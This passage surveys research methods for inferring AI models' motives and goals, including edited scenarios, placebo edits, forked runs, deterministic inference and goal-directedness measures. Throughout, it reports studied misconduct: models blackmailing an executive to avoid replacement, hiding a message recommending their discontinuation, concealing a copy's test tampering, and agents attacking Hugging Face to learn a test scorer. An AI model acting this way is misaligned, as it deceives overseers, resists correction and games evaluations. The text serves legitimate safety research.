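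An experimenter can sometimes check whether changing a scenario led the model to make an unintended inference. In another of Singh and colleagues' scenarios, a model finds a note in which an earlier copy of itself says it secretly made a test too easy, to keep AI out of autonomous weapons. The model then has to say whether it noticed anything suspicious. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, the figure fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in the other models tested. The drop is too large to be explained by R1 trusting its copy more than the employee, since it expressed doubts about the note in 12.2% of runs with the copy and 16.6% with the employee. The researchers concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self. But R1's apparent loyalty depended partly on one sentence, in which the copy hoped that the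 reader would understand its reasons, because concealment fell sharply when the researchers removed it.

Conversely, removing a real motive may change nothing, because another motive is enough to produce the behaviour. Singh and colleagues asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, then let it discover that the company's main customer was using its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed this in 65% of runs. Moving the customer from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%, which could be chance. But after the researchers had removed several other reasons for disclosure, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. Testing each reason separately would have made the country look irrelevant. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention handles this problem by fixing several outcomes together.

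The researchers also checked whether an edit had removed the motive it targeted. To remove Kimi's ethical objection, they changed the surveillance of people to surveillance of vehicles, and disclosure fell from 65% to 35%. They then asked Kimi to justify its changes to the email. It no longer mentioned human rights, but it still gave ethical reasons in 26% of runs, down from 84%. The edit had removed most of the ethical concern but not all of it, so ethical concern may affect disclosure more than the 30-point fall suggests.

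When the recipient of the email was varied, Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board but in only 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. If it had objected to the surveillance on principle and wanted the public to know, it should have told the reporter more often. Singh and colleagues infer that it was protecting people who were about to make financial decisions. The figures fit that explanation, but changing the recipient also changes what is appropriate to include in an email. Few people would mention a customer's human rights record when writing to a landlord.

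### Placebo edits and many versions of one story

A placebo edit changes the text without changing anything that should matter to the motives under test. The experimenter might change the date or add unrelated emails. If a placebo edit shifts behaviour as much as removing a threat does, the model may just be sensitive to wording. The experimenter can also test several wordings of the real edit. Each wording has its own side effects, so an effect that appears with all of them probably comes from the fact they share.

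Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, built both checks into a study at the UK AI Security Institute. They wrote 11 scenarios, some of them variations on one another, in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features randomly and independently. Six were *strategic*, meaning they affected what the model could gain or lose by misbehaving. These included a conflict over goals, a threat to the model and human review of its actions. The other six included instructions about how to behave and three placebos: the date, the names of the tags marking the model's reasoning, and the amount of irrelevant material. The study collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. The newest of these, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer their makers' latest.

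The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* measures each effect as a ratio of *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 33% to 50%. This allows comparisons between scenarios where misbehaviour is rare and ones where it is common. The study found that giving the model a goal and adding a goal conflict each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.5. Either change would raise a 20% misbehaviour rate to about 27%. In 92% of the cases where either feature had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour. Threats had less consistent effects.

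Changing the date and the tag names made very little difference, so the effects of goals and conflicts are unlikely to be just reactions to a changed prompt. Adding irrelevant material, however, increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. A longer story may distract a model or seem more realistic to it, so an experimenter who adds three paragraphs about a threat to one version should add three irrelevant paragraphs to the other.

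Järviniemi and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the behaviour the strategic features explained. They compared how well three statistical models fitted the data: one with the strategic features, one with the other six, and one with all 12. Call the improvement over a model with none of the features *A*, *B* and *C* respectively. The strategic share is then:

(A + (C − B)) / 2C

This averages what the strategic features add on their own and what they add when the others are already included. If *A* is 60, *B* is 50 and *C* is 100, the share is 55%. The share was between 30% and 70% for most models, and the average was slightly above half. It depends heavily on which 12 features the researchers chose, so it does not mean that half of a model's misbehaviour is strategic.

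Even in this study, one edit could change several things. In one scenario, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when their goals did not conflict with the user's, but often failed to when the goals conflicted. In the transcripts of these failures, the models often asked the user for clarification first, which is reasonable when instructions conflict. The conflict also made these models somewhat more likely to say that they were being tested.

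The way researchers choose a scenario can make a feature seem to motivate misbehaviour when it doesn't. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no misbehaviour in their first drafts, so they revised the scenarios until some appeared. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 drafts of a story containing a threat and keeps the one that produces the most misbehaviour. That draft probably did so partly because of some quirk in how its details combine. Removing the threat disturbs that combination, so misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat didn't motivate it. *Agentic Misalignment* also revised its scenario to bring out the behaviour, so it is open to this criticism. To reduce the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, so that they weren't tuning the stories only to the versions with a threat.

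*SchemeArena* (2026) addresses the objection that models are only following instructions. Its scenarios separately vary whether the model has a long-term goal, what pressure it is under, how much strategic guidance it receives, and how closely it is monitored. Scenarios without an assigned goal or hints test what a model tends to do, while those with them test what it can do. This distinction prevents a model's success at following a hint from being counted as evidence that it has a goal of its own.

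Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether misbehaving would achieve anything, which bears more directly on goals than the other features they changed. A model that hides a message to avoid being discontinued should have less reason to hide it if it will be discontinued anyway. Changing this feature had only a small effect. The researchers take that as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent parts of the story than to the consequences of their actions. But they had described the consequences more subtly than the threats and conflicts, and they don't know whether the models understood them. Stating the consequences as prominently as the threat, and asking the model afterwards what it thought would happen, would make this a much stronger test.

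## Restoring a run part-way and continuing it differently

A model that blackmails an executive may write several pages of reasoning first. If the experimenter changes the scenario and starts again, the reasoning changes from the first line onward, and it is hard to tell which step led to the threat. By forking the run part-way, the experimenter can keep everything up to a chosen point and change one thing there.

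### Saving a state and changing one thing

Suppose a language model has steered the simulated warehouse robot for 40 steps and is about to choose its next move. To fork the run there, an experimenter would:

1. save the environment (where the robot, the boxes and the dock are), the state of the random-number generator, and the history that the model can see;
2. restore all three in two branches;
3. change one action, observation or thought in one branch, and nothing in the other;
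4. let the model continue many times from each branch, and count how often it does the thing in question.

Say the latest observation puts the battery at 20%, and the experimenter changes this to 90% in one branch. The robot then goes to the dock in 60 of 100 unedited continuations and in 35 of 100 edited ones, a difference of 0.25. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.068

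The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 0.12 to 0.38, so the battery reading very probably affected the decision. The robot still went to the dock in 35 continuations with a nearly full battery, so something else also sends it there. This estimate holds only for step 40 of this run. The same edit might have a much larger effect at step 10, or none once the robot is already turning into the dock.

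This edit changes what the model sees but leaves the simulated battery at 20%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn about such mismatches. If an agent deletes a file by mistake, an experimenter can edit the mistake out of the history, but the file is still missing, and the agent is in a situation that could not have come about naturally. Editing the history this way measures how seeing the mistake affects the agent. To measure the mistake's full effect, the experimenter has to fork the run before it happened.

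Editing a run's history can have very large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers had models play a repeated game that rewards cooperation, and replaced most of an 80-round record with an invented record of cooperation. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. Someone who saw only the original games might have thought the model wanted to win at the other players' expense. In another experiment, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's thoughts and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory file. Models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct it.

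### A restart is also a second chance

The unedited branch has to go through the same saving and restoring as the edited one, because restarting an agent can change the outcome by itself. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built this control into a test of whether one AI model can repair another's failed run. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, issuing refunds and booking damaged stock. For each failure, a second model read the whole run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the run to just before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's own original action, as a placebo. The score is

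causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Another test replayed the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time, although every one of these runs had originally failed. After subtracting the placebo, the score was −0.6 points, which differs from zero only by chance. Without that subtraction, an edit that did nothing would have looked like a modest success.

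The placebo also has to start from the same step as the edit. In one failed run, a customer had not received a correct email about compensation. Seven of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times, although it succeeded in three of five with the original refund. With so few continuations, the difference between one and three successes could easily be due to chance. But across all 62 failures, agents recovered in 3.5% of continuations when restarted at their first irreversible action, far less often than at random steps. Part of that gap comes from selection, since Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recovered at most once in five restarts at that point.

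A high score shows that an action rescues the run, but not what went wrong. Canale and Soulis also distinguish an effective intervention from the original cause of a failure. The distinction matters for tests of goals too. If an experimenter replaces one of the robot's moves with a drive to the far end of the building, the robot may dock less often simply because the dock is now further away.

### Identical replay and equivalent replay

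A replay can be exact in two senses. An *identical* replay reproduces the original run step by step when nobody edits anything. A replay that matches *in distribution* may take a different course each time, but each possible course has the same probability as it had in the original run. An experimenter needs identical replay to show that one particular run would have ended differently without a certain message. A match in distribution is enough to show that a battery reading makes docking 25 percentage points more likely.

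Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested their own snapshots of a simulated environment in which an agent's tools fail at random, in either 5% or 20% of calls. A fixed script chose the actions instead of a language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states and used digital fingerprints to check that every restored copy was identical to its snapshot.

Software usually takes its random numbers from a long fixed sequence determined by a starting number called the *seed*. With the same seed, five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 states at the lower rate of tool failure and in 20 at the higher one. The copies started the sequence again, while the original run was already partway through it, so their tools failed at different moments. The snapshots had recorded everything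 except the run's position in the sequence. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position as well, the restored runs matched the original in all 24 states.

Comparing copies with each other therefore proves little about whether the restore was accurate. The way to check that is to restore an unedited state and compare its continuation with the original run's. Comparing only the final results would also have missed the problem, because the script repeated failed calls until they worked and so always reached the same result. Nobody has measured how much such a mismatch changes a language model's behaviour.

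If 100 continuations all start with the same random sequence, they all meet the same tool failures, so the experimenter has 100 samples of the model's choices but only one sample of the environment's random events. The interval of 0.12 to 0.38 would then be too narrow for any claim about what the robot does in general. Giving each continuation its own sequence avoids this. An experimenter can also pair the branches, so that the first edited and the first unedited continuation share one sequence, the second pair shares another, and so on. Both continuations in a pair then face the same random events, at least until the robot acts differently in one of them and the random numbers determine different events.

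A restore can also fail without an error message. In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a saved copy of the database files, but nothing changed because the program was still using the version in its memory.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model adds its own randomness when it draws each token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should get the same answer every time, but often it doesn't. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that when Berk Atil and colleagues repeated the same tests at temperature zero in 2024, accuracy could vary by double-digit percentages between runs.

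Computers round every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that the resulting variation in a language model's output comes mainly from other people's requests. A server handles requests in batches, the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums, and the number of users changes from moment to moment. The usual explanation had been that a graphics chip does many additions at once and may not finish them in a fixed order. But as the developer Simon Willison (2025) recounts, a typical pass through a language model contains hardly any operations whose order varies in that way.

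When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change everything it writes afterwards. In the lab's test, which Chugh describes in a blog post, a model with 235 billion parameters answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The runs produced 80 different answers in total. The most common appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched word for word less than 8% of the time.

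The lab fixed this by rewriting the operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the lab's work on OpenAI's forum, 1,000 runs then produced the same answer. The rewritten operations are slower, however. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a program for running language models, compared with 61.5% for the lab's own version. SGLang's method also works when the model samples at random, so an experimenter can repeat a random run exactly. *CoRun* (2026) proposes reducing the slowdown by padding the batches to a repeatable shape, which allows most of the faster operations to be kept.

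Few commercial services offer any of this. *LLM-42* (2026) finds that deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company. None of the four comparable pairs of replies matched, although the service may have ignored the seed. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched.

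Variation in server load matters less than it seems for the warehouse fork, because the experimenter already runs each branch 100 times and the variation affects both branches alike if the runs alternate. But an experimenter who reruns a case only once at temperature zero could mistake a change caused by server load for an effect of the edit.

### Which thoughts affect the decision

Researchers can fork a run at any sentence of the model's written reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with the blackmail scenario from *Agentic Misalignment*. They collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models, cut each run before every sentence in turn, and let the model continue 100 times from each cut. Another model sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the replacement to explicit blackmail.

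To measure what a sentence does, Macar and colleagues compared responses with the sentence in place against responses in which the model wrote something else at that point. Write S for the original sentence, T for the new one, and A and A′ for the type of response in the two cases:

importance of S = D<sub>KL</sub>[ p(A′ given that T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(A) ]

D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The warehouse robot has a 35% chance of docking in one case and a 60% chance in the other, so the divergence is 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.60) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.40), or about 0.13.

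A model that loses a sentence may write much the same thing a few lines later, which complicates the simple measure of importance. By that measure, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. Macar and colleagues also measured *resilience*. After cutting a sentence and letting the model continue, they looked for the closest match to it in the new text. If the match was close enough, they cut again at that point and repeated the process. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survived. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which that content never reappeared.

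Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to get rid of, lasting about one to four rounds. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003. An importance of 0.003 means that removing the sentence shifted at most about 4 percentage points of probability between types of response. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email the executive about his affair, mattered more. Adding self-preservation sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail.

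The recalculated measure has a weakness, since the experimenters do not choose which continuations leave the idea out. A continuation that never returns to the idea of survival may also differ in other ways, such as leading to a polite farewell email. Such differences would normally make the removed sentence look more important than it was, so they are unlikely to explain a result near zero.

### Text the model would not have written

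Earlier researchers had usually tested reasoning by writing a sentence themselves and inserting it. Macar and colleagues compared that method with resampling, using new sentences that expressed something that might discourage blackmail, such as doubt or an ethical concern. Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from a different run of the same model. For the resampled edits, the model produced many possible next sentences at the point of the edit, and the researchers picked ones close in meaning to what they wanted.

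Resampled sentences changed the final behaviour far more than the other kinds, which all had effects near zero. In some cases, resampled sentences ended blackmail altogether. In one case, the model was noting that only the executive could start the shutdown when the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this". The model went back to the email containing that information, quoted it and carried on. The inserted sentence gave the model nothing specific to doubt, whereas a doubt that the model produces itself at that point is more likely to concern something in its plan.

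Handwritten and resampled sentences differed less in their immediate effects than in their final ones. A judge that looked only at the text next to the edit found a change of plan after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of resampled ones. So the models often reacted to a handwritten sentence and then, it seems, returned to what they had been doing. The comparison may also have unfairly favored resampling, because the researchers matched sentences by overall similarity, and a resampled expression of doubt could include a specific objection that the handwritten one lacked.

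Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found that inserting one sentence into a model's reasoning could often change its move. They used GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the earlier grid experiments, in a nine-by-nine grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They stopped the model part-way through its reasoning, added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, and made it answer at once. The model switched every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the answer in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption alone explains little of the effect.

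The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because their setups differed. The sentence in the grid study named a move and the model had to answer immediately, whereas the blackmail edits expressed general hesitation and the model could go on thinking for pages. An edit can control the next action without affecting the final one, so experimenters should measure both.

Okcu and colleagues also took the reasoning from one decision and attached it to the grid from another. The model gave the move that fitted the inserted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that grid only 0.13 to 0.17. It still had the same instruction and could see the goal square, yet it mostly followed text about a different position. When researchers test for goals by editing a model's reasoning, a change in its action therefore shows that the action depends on the text,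 but gives very little evidence about whether the model's goal has changed.

Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues found a place in the network where the activity predicted how settled the model's choice was, but their edits did not let them control that choice. Pushing the activity there towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as a random push of the same size. Replacing the whole state over the last 12 tokens with the state from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases.

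The study takes its name from a measure of how well a model's actions fit its own apparent beliefs and values:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best action, given the beliefs − expected value of the action taken

Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from the moves it made. The gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, although the estimates of the model's position became less accurate. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on what it knew, without making its beliefs about the grid more accurate. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

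### When a motive leaves no sentence

*Thought Branches* treats its null finding as suggestive but not definitive evidence that the models did not care about being replaced, because what a model writes may not match what happens inside it. Macar and colleagues still take the finding seriously because, they argue, a model facing a complicated situation has to write its goals and conclusions down in order to use them. If so, turning its attention to survival should have made some difference.

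But the experiment removed a sentence about the threat and left the threat in the prompt. The model could still read that it was about to be wiped and respond to that without ever writing "I must survive". The prompt seems to matter a good deal, since blackmail almost disappeared in the control version, which had neither the threat nor the goal conflict.

Another experiment in *Thought Branches* shows how a hint can influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the opening sentences of that reasoning, and had it finish 100 times. The more of the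 old reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. This increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Models with a hint also wrote "Wait", which often comes before a change of mind, 30% less often than models without one.

A wish to stay in operation could work in the same way. It might make the model slightly more interested in the executive's affair and slightly less inclined to look for alternatives, without any single sentence in its reasoning mattering much. Adapting the hint experiment, an experimenter could test this by taking reasoning that a model wrote under threat, removing every mention of survival, and attaching it to a version of the story in which nobody plans to replace the model. If blackmail became more common as the experimenter included more of the reasoning, the threat would have been shaping that reasoning throughout.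 The test still wouldn't distinguish a wish to survive from a sense of how such stories go.

### Motives read from transcripts

Most explanations of what an agent was trying to do come from reading what it wrote. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI agents classify 41 papers on why language-model agents fail. One classifier found one paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three. These counts are rough because the classifiers saw only summaries of the papers.

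In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the program scoring their test worked, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators' main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

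The conclusion is plausible because it fits both what many agents wrote and their situation, since many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. But sentences about survival were also common enough in the blackmail runs for researchers to study them as a category, and removing them made almost no difference. Readers can agree about a transcript and still be wrong about causes. GPT-6 Astra came first when Canale and Soulis scored their 13 models by how often each picked the step that the others thought decisive, but eighth when they scored actual repairs. The differences in repair were too small for a reliable ranking, but the two scores were only loosely related (rank correlation 0.43).

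METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either, so the investigators could not continue that model's runs from a saved point. They did other experiments at OpenAI, but their argument about the motive relies mainly on what the agents wrote. They left the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances outside the scope of their investigation.

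With access to the model, an experimenter could test the motive by restoring an agent to the moment before it joined the attack. One branch would add a message explaining exactly how the scoring worked, another would add the answers to the test, and a third would add an equally long message about something irrelevant. If the agents' motive was to understand the scoring, the explanation should make them much less likely to join, and the answers should have less effect. Restoring everything else would be harder, because about 700 agents took part and each read what the others wrote. The saved state would have to include all of them, or the experimenter would have to replay the others' recorded messages to an agent that no longer behaved as it had when they wrote them.

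## Measuring how goal-directed a system is, and inferring which goal it has

A robot that reaches the dock in 60 of 100 runs may be pursuing that goal only weakly, or it may be pursuing it strongly but getting lost. It may also be pursuing something else near the dock. Researchers have proposed ways to measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal and to infer which goal it pursues. Both kinds of method need assumptions about what the system can do.

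### Performance compared with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its abilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it. Their score compares how well the model does with how well it could do:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

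Each term is an average over many runs, and random performance is what a policy would achieve by picking actions at random.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Suppose there are four blocks, with heights spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. The model can't measure perfectly, so suppose that full use of its abilities would produce towers of 16.8 cm on average. If its towers actually average 15.9 cm, its score is

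(15.9 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.5

Suppose a second model is so bad at measuring that it could average at most 15.6 cm. If it does average 15.6 cm, it scores 1, although its towers are shorter than the first model's. A score of 0 means that a model does no better than random, and a negative score means that it does worse. The first model would score about −0.17 if its towers averaged 14.7 cm. A model that reliably picks short blocks may be pursuing some other goal very competently. A score clearly above 1 means that the experimenter has underestimated the model's abilities.

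To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging 25 measurements of a 10 cm block would cut the typical error from 1 cm to 0.2 cm. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task by adding recorded errors to the true heights and stacking the two blocks with the largest estimates. The average height of these simulated towers estimates what the model could achieve with full use of its abilities.

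The other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model knew the heights of the blocks and only had to say how to divide them. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to 20% of its own updates. The last task was the same, except that the model also had to measure the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

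The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the scores are for models that are now old. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. Most of the eight fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and remarked that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't.

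The score separated goal-directedness from performance. No model built the two equal towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on that task because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified arrangement as a separate task, but no better than the others at the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers made a tower of blocks fall and recorded whether each model rebuilt it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained far below what it could have built.

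The method assumes that models make a full effort on the subtasks. If a model estimates a single block's height as carelessly as it does in the larger task, the experimenter will mistake the carelessness for lack of ability, and the model will score 1. The experimenter can also mistake lack of ability for carelessness, because a model may be able to do each step but not combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although in the tasks with two towers they needed a hint that the first arrangement they thought of might not be the best.

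A low score also doesn't mean that a model lacks goals, because the score measures only how strongly the model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 25 times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that balances getting food against saving energy.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

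MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's intentional stance into a formula called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG instead measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. The goal is represented as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number.

The prediction has to allow for mistakes. If it assumed that the system always chose the best action, a single wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could have and, for each level, take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible otherwise. For a single decision, these policies have a simple form:

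probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action)

When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more and more certain, and a negative β favours the worst one. The measure uses whichever β predicts the system's behaviour best:

MEG = highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

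The second logarithm is the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely. For a series of decisions, one adds up the differences.

Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to the mouse moving towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction equal probability yields ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

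We can read these numbers as amounts of evidence. If the first mouse makes ten choices and goes to the cheese eight times, its behaviour is about seven times as likely under the best prediction as under random choice (e<sup>10 × 0.193</sup> ≈ 6.9). Longer tasks allow higher scores because they provide more evidence, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

Doubling all the utilities makes no difference to MEG, because halving β cancels it out. A system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting cheese, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give such scores a minus sign. Everitt and colleagues make the more basic objection that the measure does not separate goals from ability. A mouse with a poor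 sense of smell that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 however hard it tries.

If the experimenter doesn't know what the goal might be, they choose the features of the world it could concern and search for the utility function over those features that gives the highest MEG. In the mouse and cheese example, there are effectively only three utility functions to try: those of a mouse that prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

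The search can find the wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a four-by-ten grid where an agent had to walk past a cliff to a goal region. They enlarged the region from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. The policy's MEG for the true goal fell as the region grew, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of pursuing that goal. But when the researchers searched for a goal instead of using the true one, the MEG of the goal they found stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its route better than the true reward did.

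The choice of features matters just as much. If the features include the system's own actions, any system that never varies its behaviour can get the maximum score, because one can always say its goal was to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

The choice of test situations can also determine which goal scores highest. Suppose the warehouse robot can either dock or keep working, and docks only when its battery is empty. If the battery is empty in every test, the robot scores 0.69 both for wanting to dock and for wanting a charged battery. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a choice affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, the score for the intermediate step can't be lower than the score for the outcome. Now suppose we devalue the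 outcome by starting half the tests with a full battery. The robot docks half the time, so a general preference for docking predicts its choices no better than guessing, and that score falls to zero. Wanting a charged battery still predicts the choice perfectly when the battery is empty. When the battery is full, either choice leaves the robot charged, so the prediction is only a guess, and the score for wanting a charged battery averages 0.35 across all the tests.

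### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random behaviour, which is a weak rival. A robot with a fixed habit of driving east would get a high score for seeking an east-wall dock, since it is far from random. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with habits instead. They consider two ways of describing a system: as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an *agent*, which chooses actions that serve a goal. If the two are equally likely beforehand, then

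probability of being an agent = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the candidate goals, and D is their probability averaged over all the candidate devices.

They illustrated this with a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons, which were the candidate goals. A candidate device chose its move using only its previous move and what was in the square ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple device was unlikely to end up there.

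The answer depends on which goals and devices are on the list. A rule for turning at walls explained the movement of a wall-following triangle well. The triangle could also be described as wanting to avoid bumping into walls, but that goal was not among the four. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Orseau and colleagues' method classed it as an agent if goals could change during a run, and as a device if they could not. Because the method picks the better of two explanations, it can favor one even when both are poor. It gave random movement a 92% probability of being a device, although neither description predicted the movement well.

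A system can also count as an agent without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network responds directly to the position on the board. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, whereas the description of it as an agent, "it wants to win", is short. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because both of its descriptions are short.

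### When more runs add nothing

Suppose the dock is on the east wall and an experimenter is considering two explanations of the robot's journeys: it seeks the dock, or it drives east from habit. Either way, the robot has a 90% chance of ending a run at the dock, since it sometimes gets stuck. Each run changes the odds between the explanations as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if it seeks the dock / probability of the result if it drives east)

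The ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 when it fails. After a thousand runs, the experimenter will know accurately how often the robot reaches the dock, but the odds between the two explanations will not have changed.

If the experimenter moves the dock to the west wall, a robot that seeks the dock still has a 90% chance of arriving, while one that drives east from habit might have a 5% chance. Each arrival now multiplies the odds in favour of dock-seeking by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. Even an experimenter who initially thought the habit 100 times as likely would favour dock-seeking by about 3 to 1 after two arrivals and 58 to 1 after three. Each failure to arrive divides the odds by 9.5.

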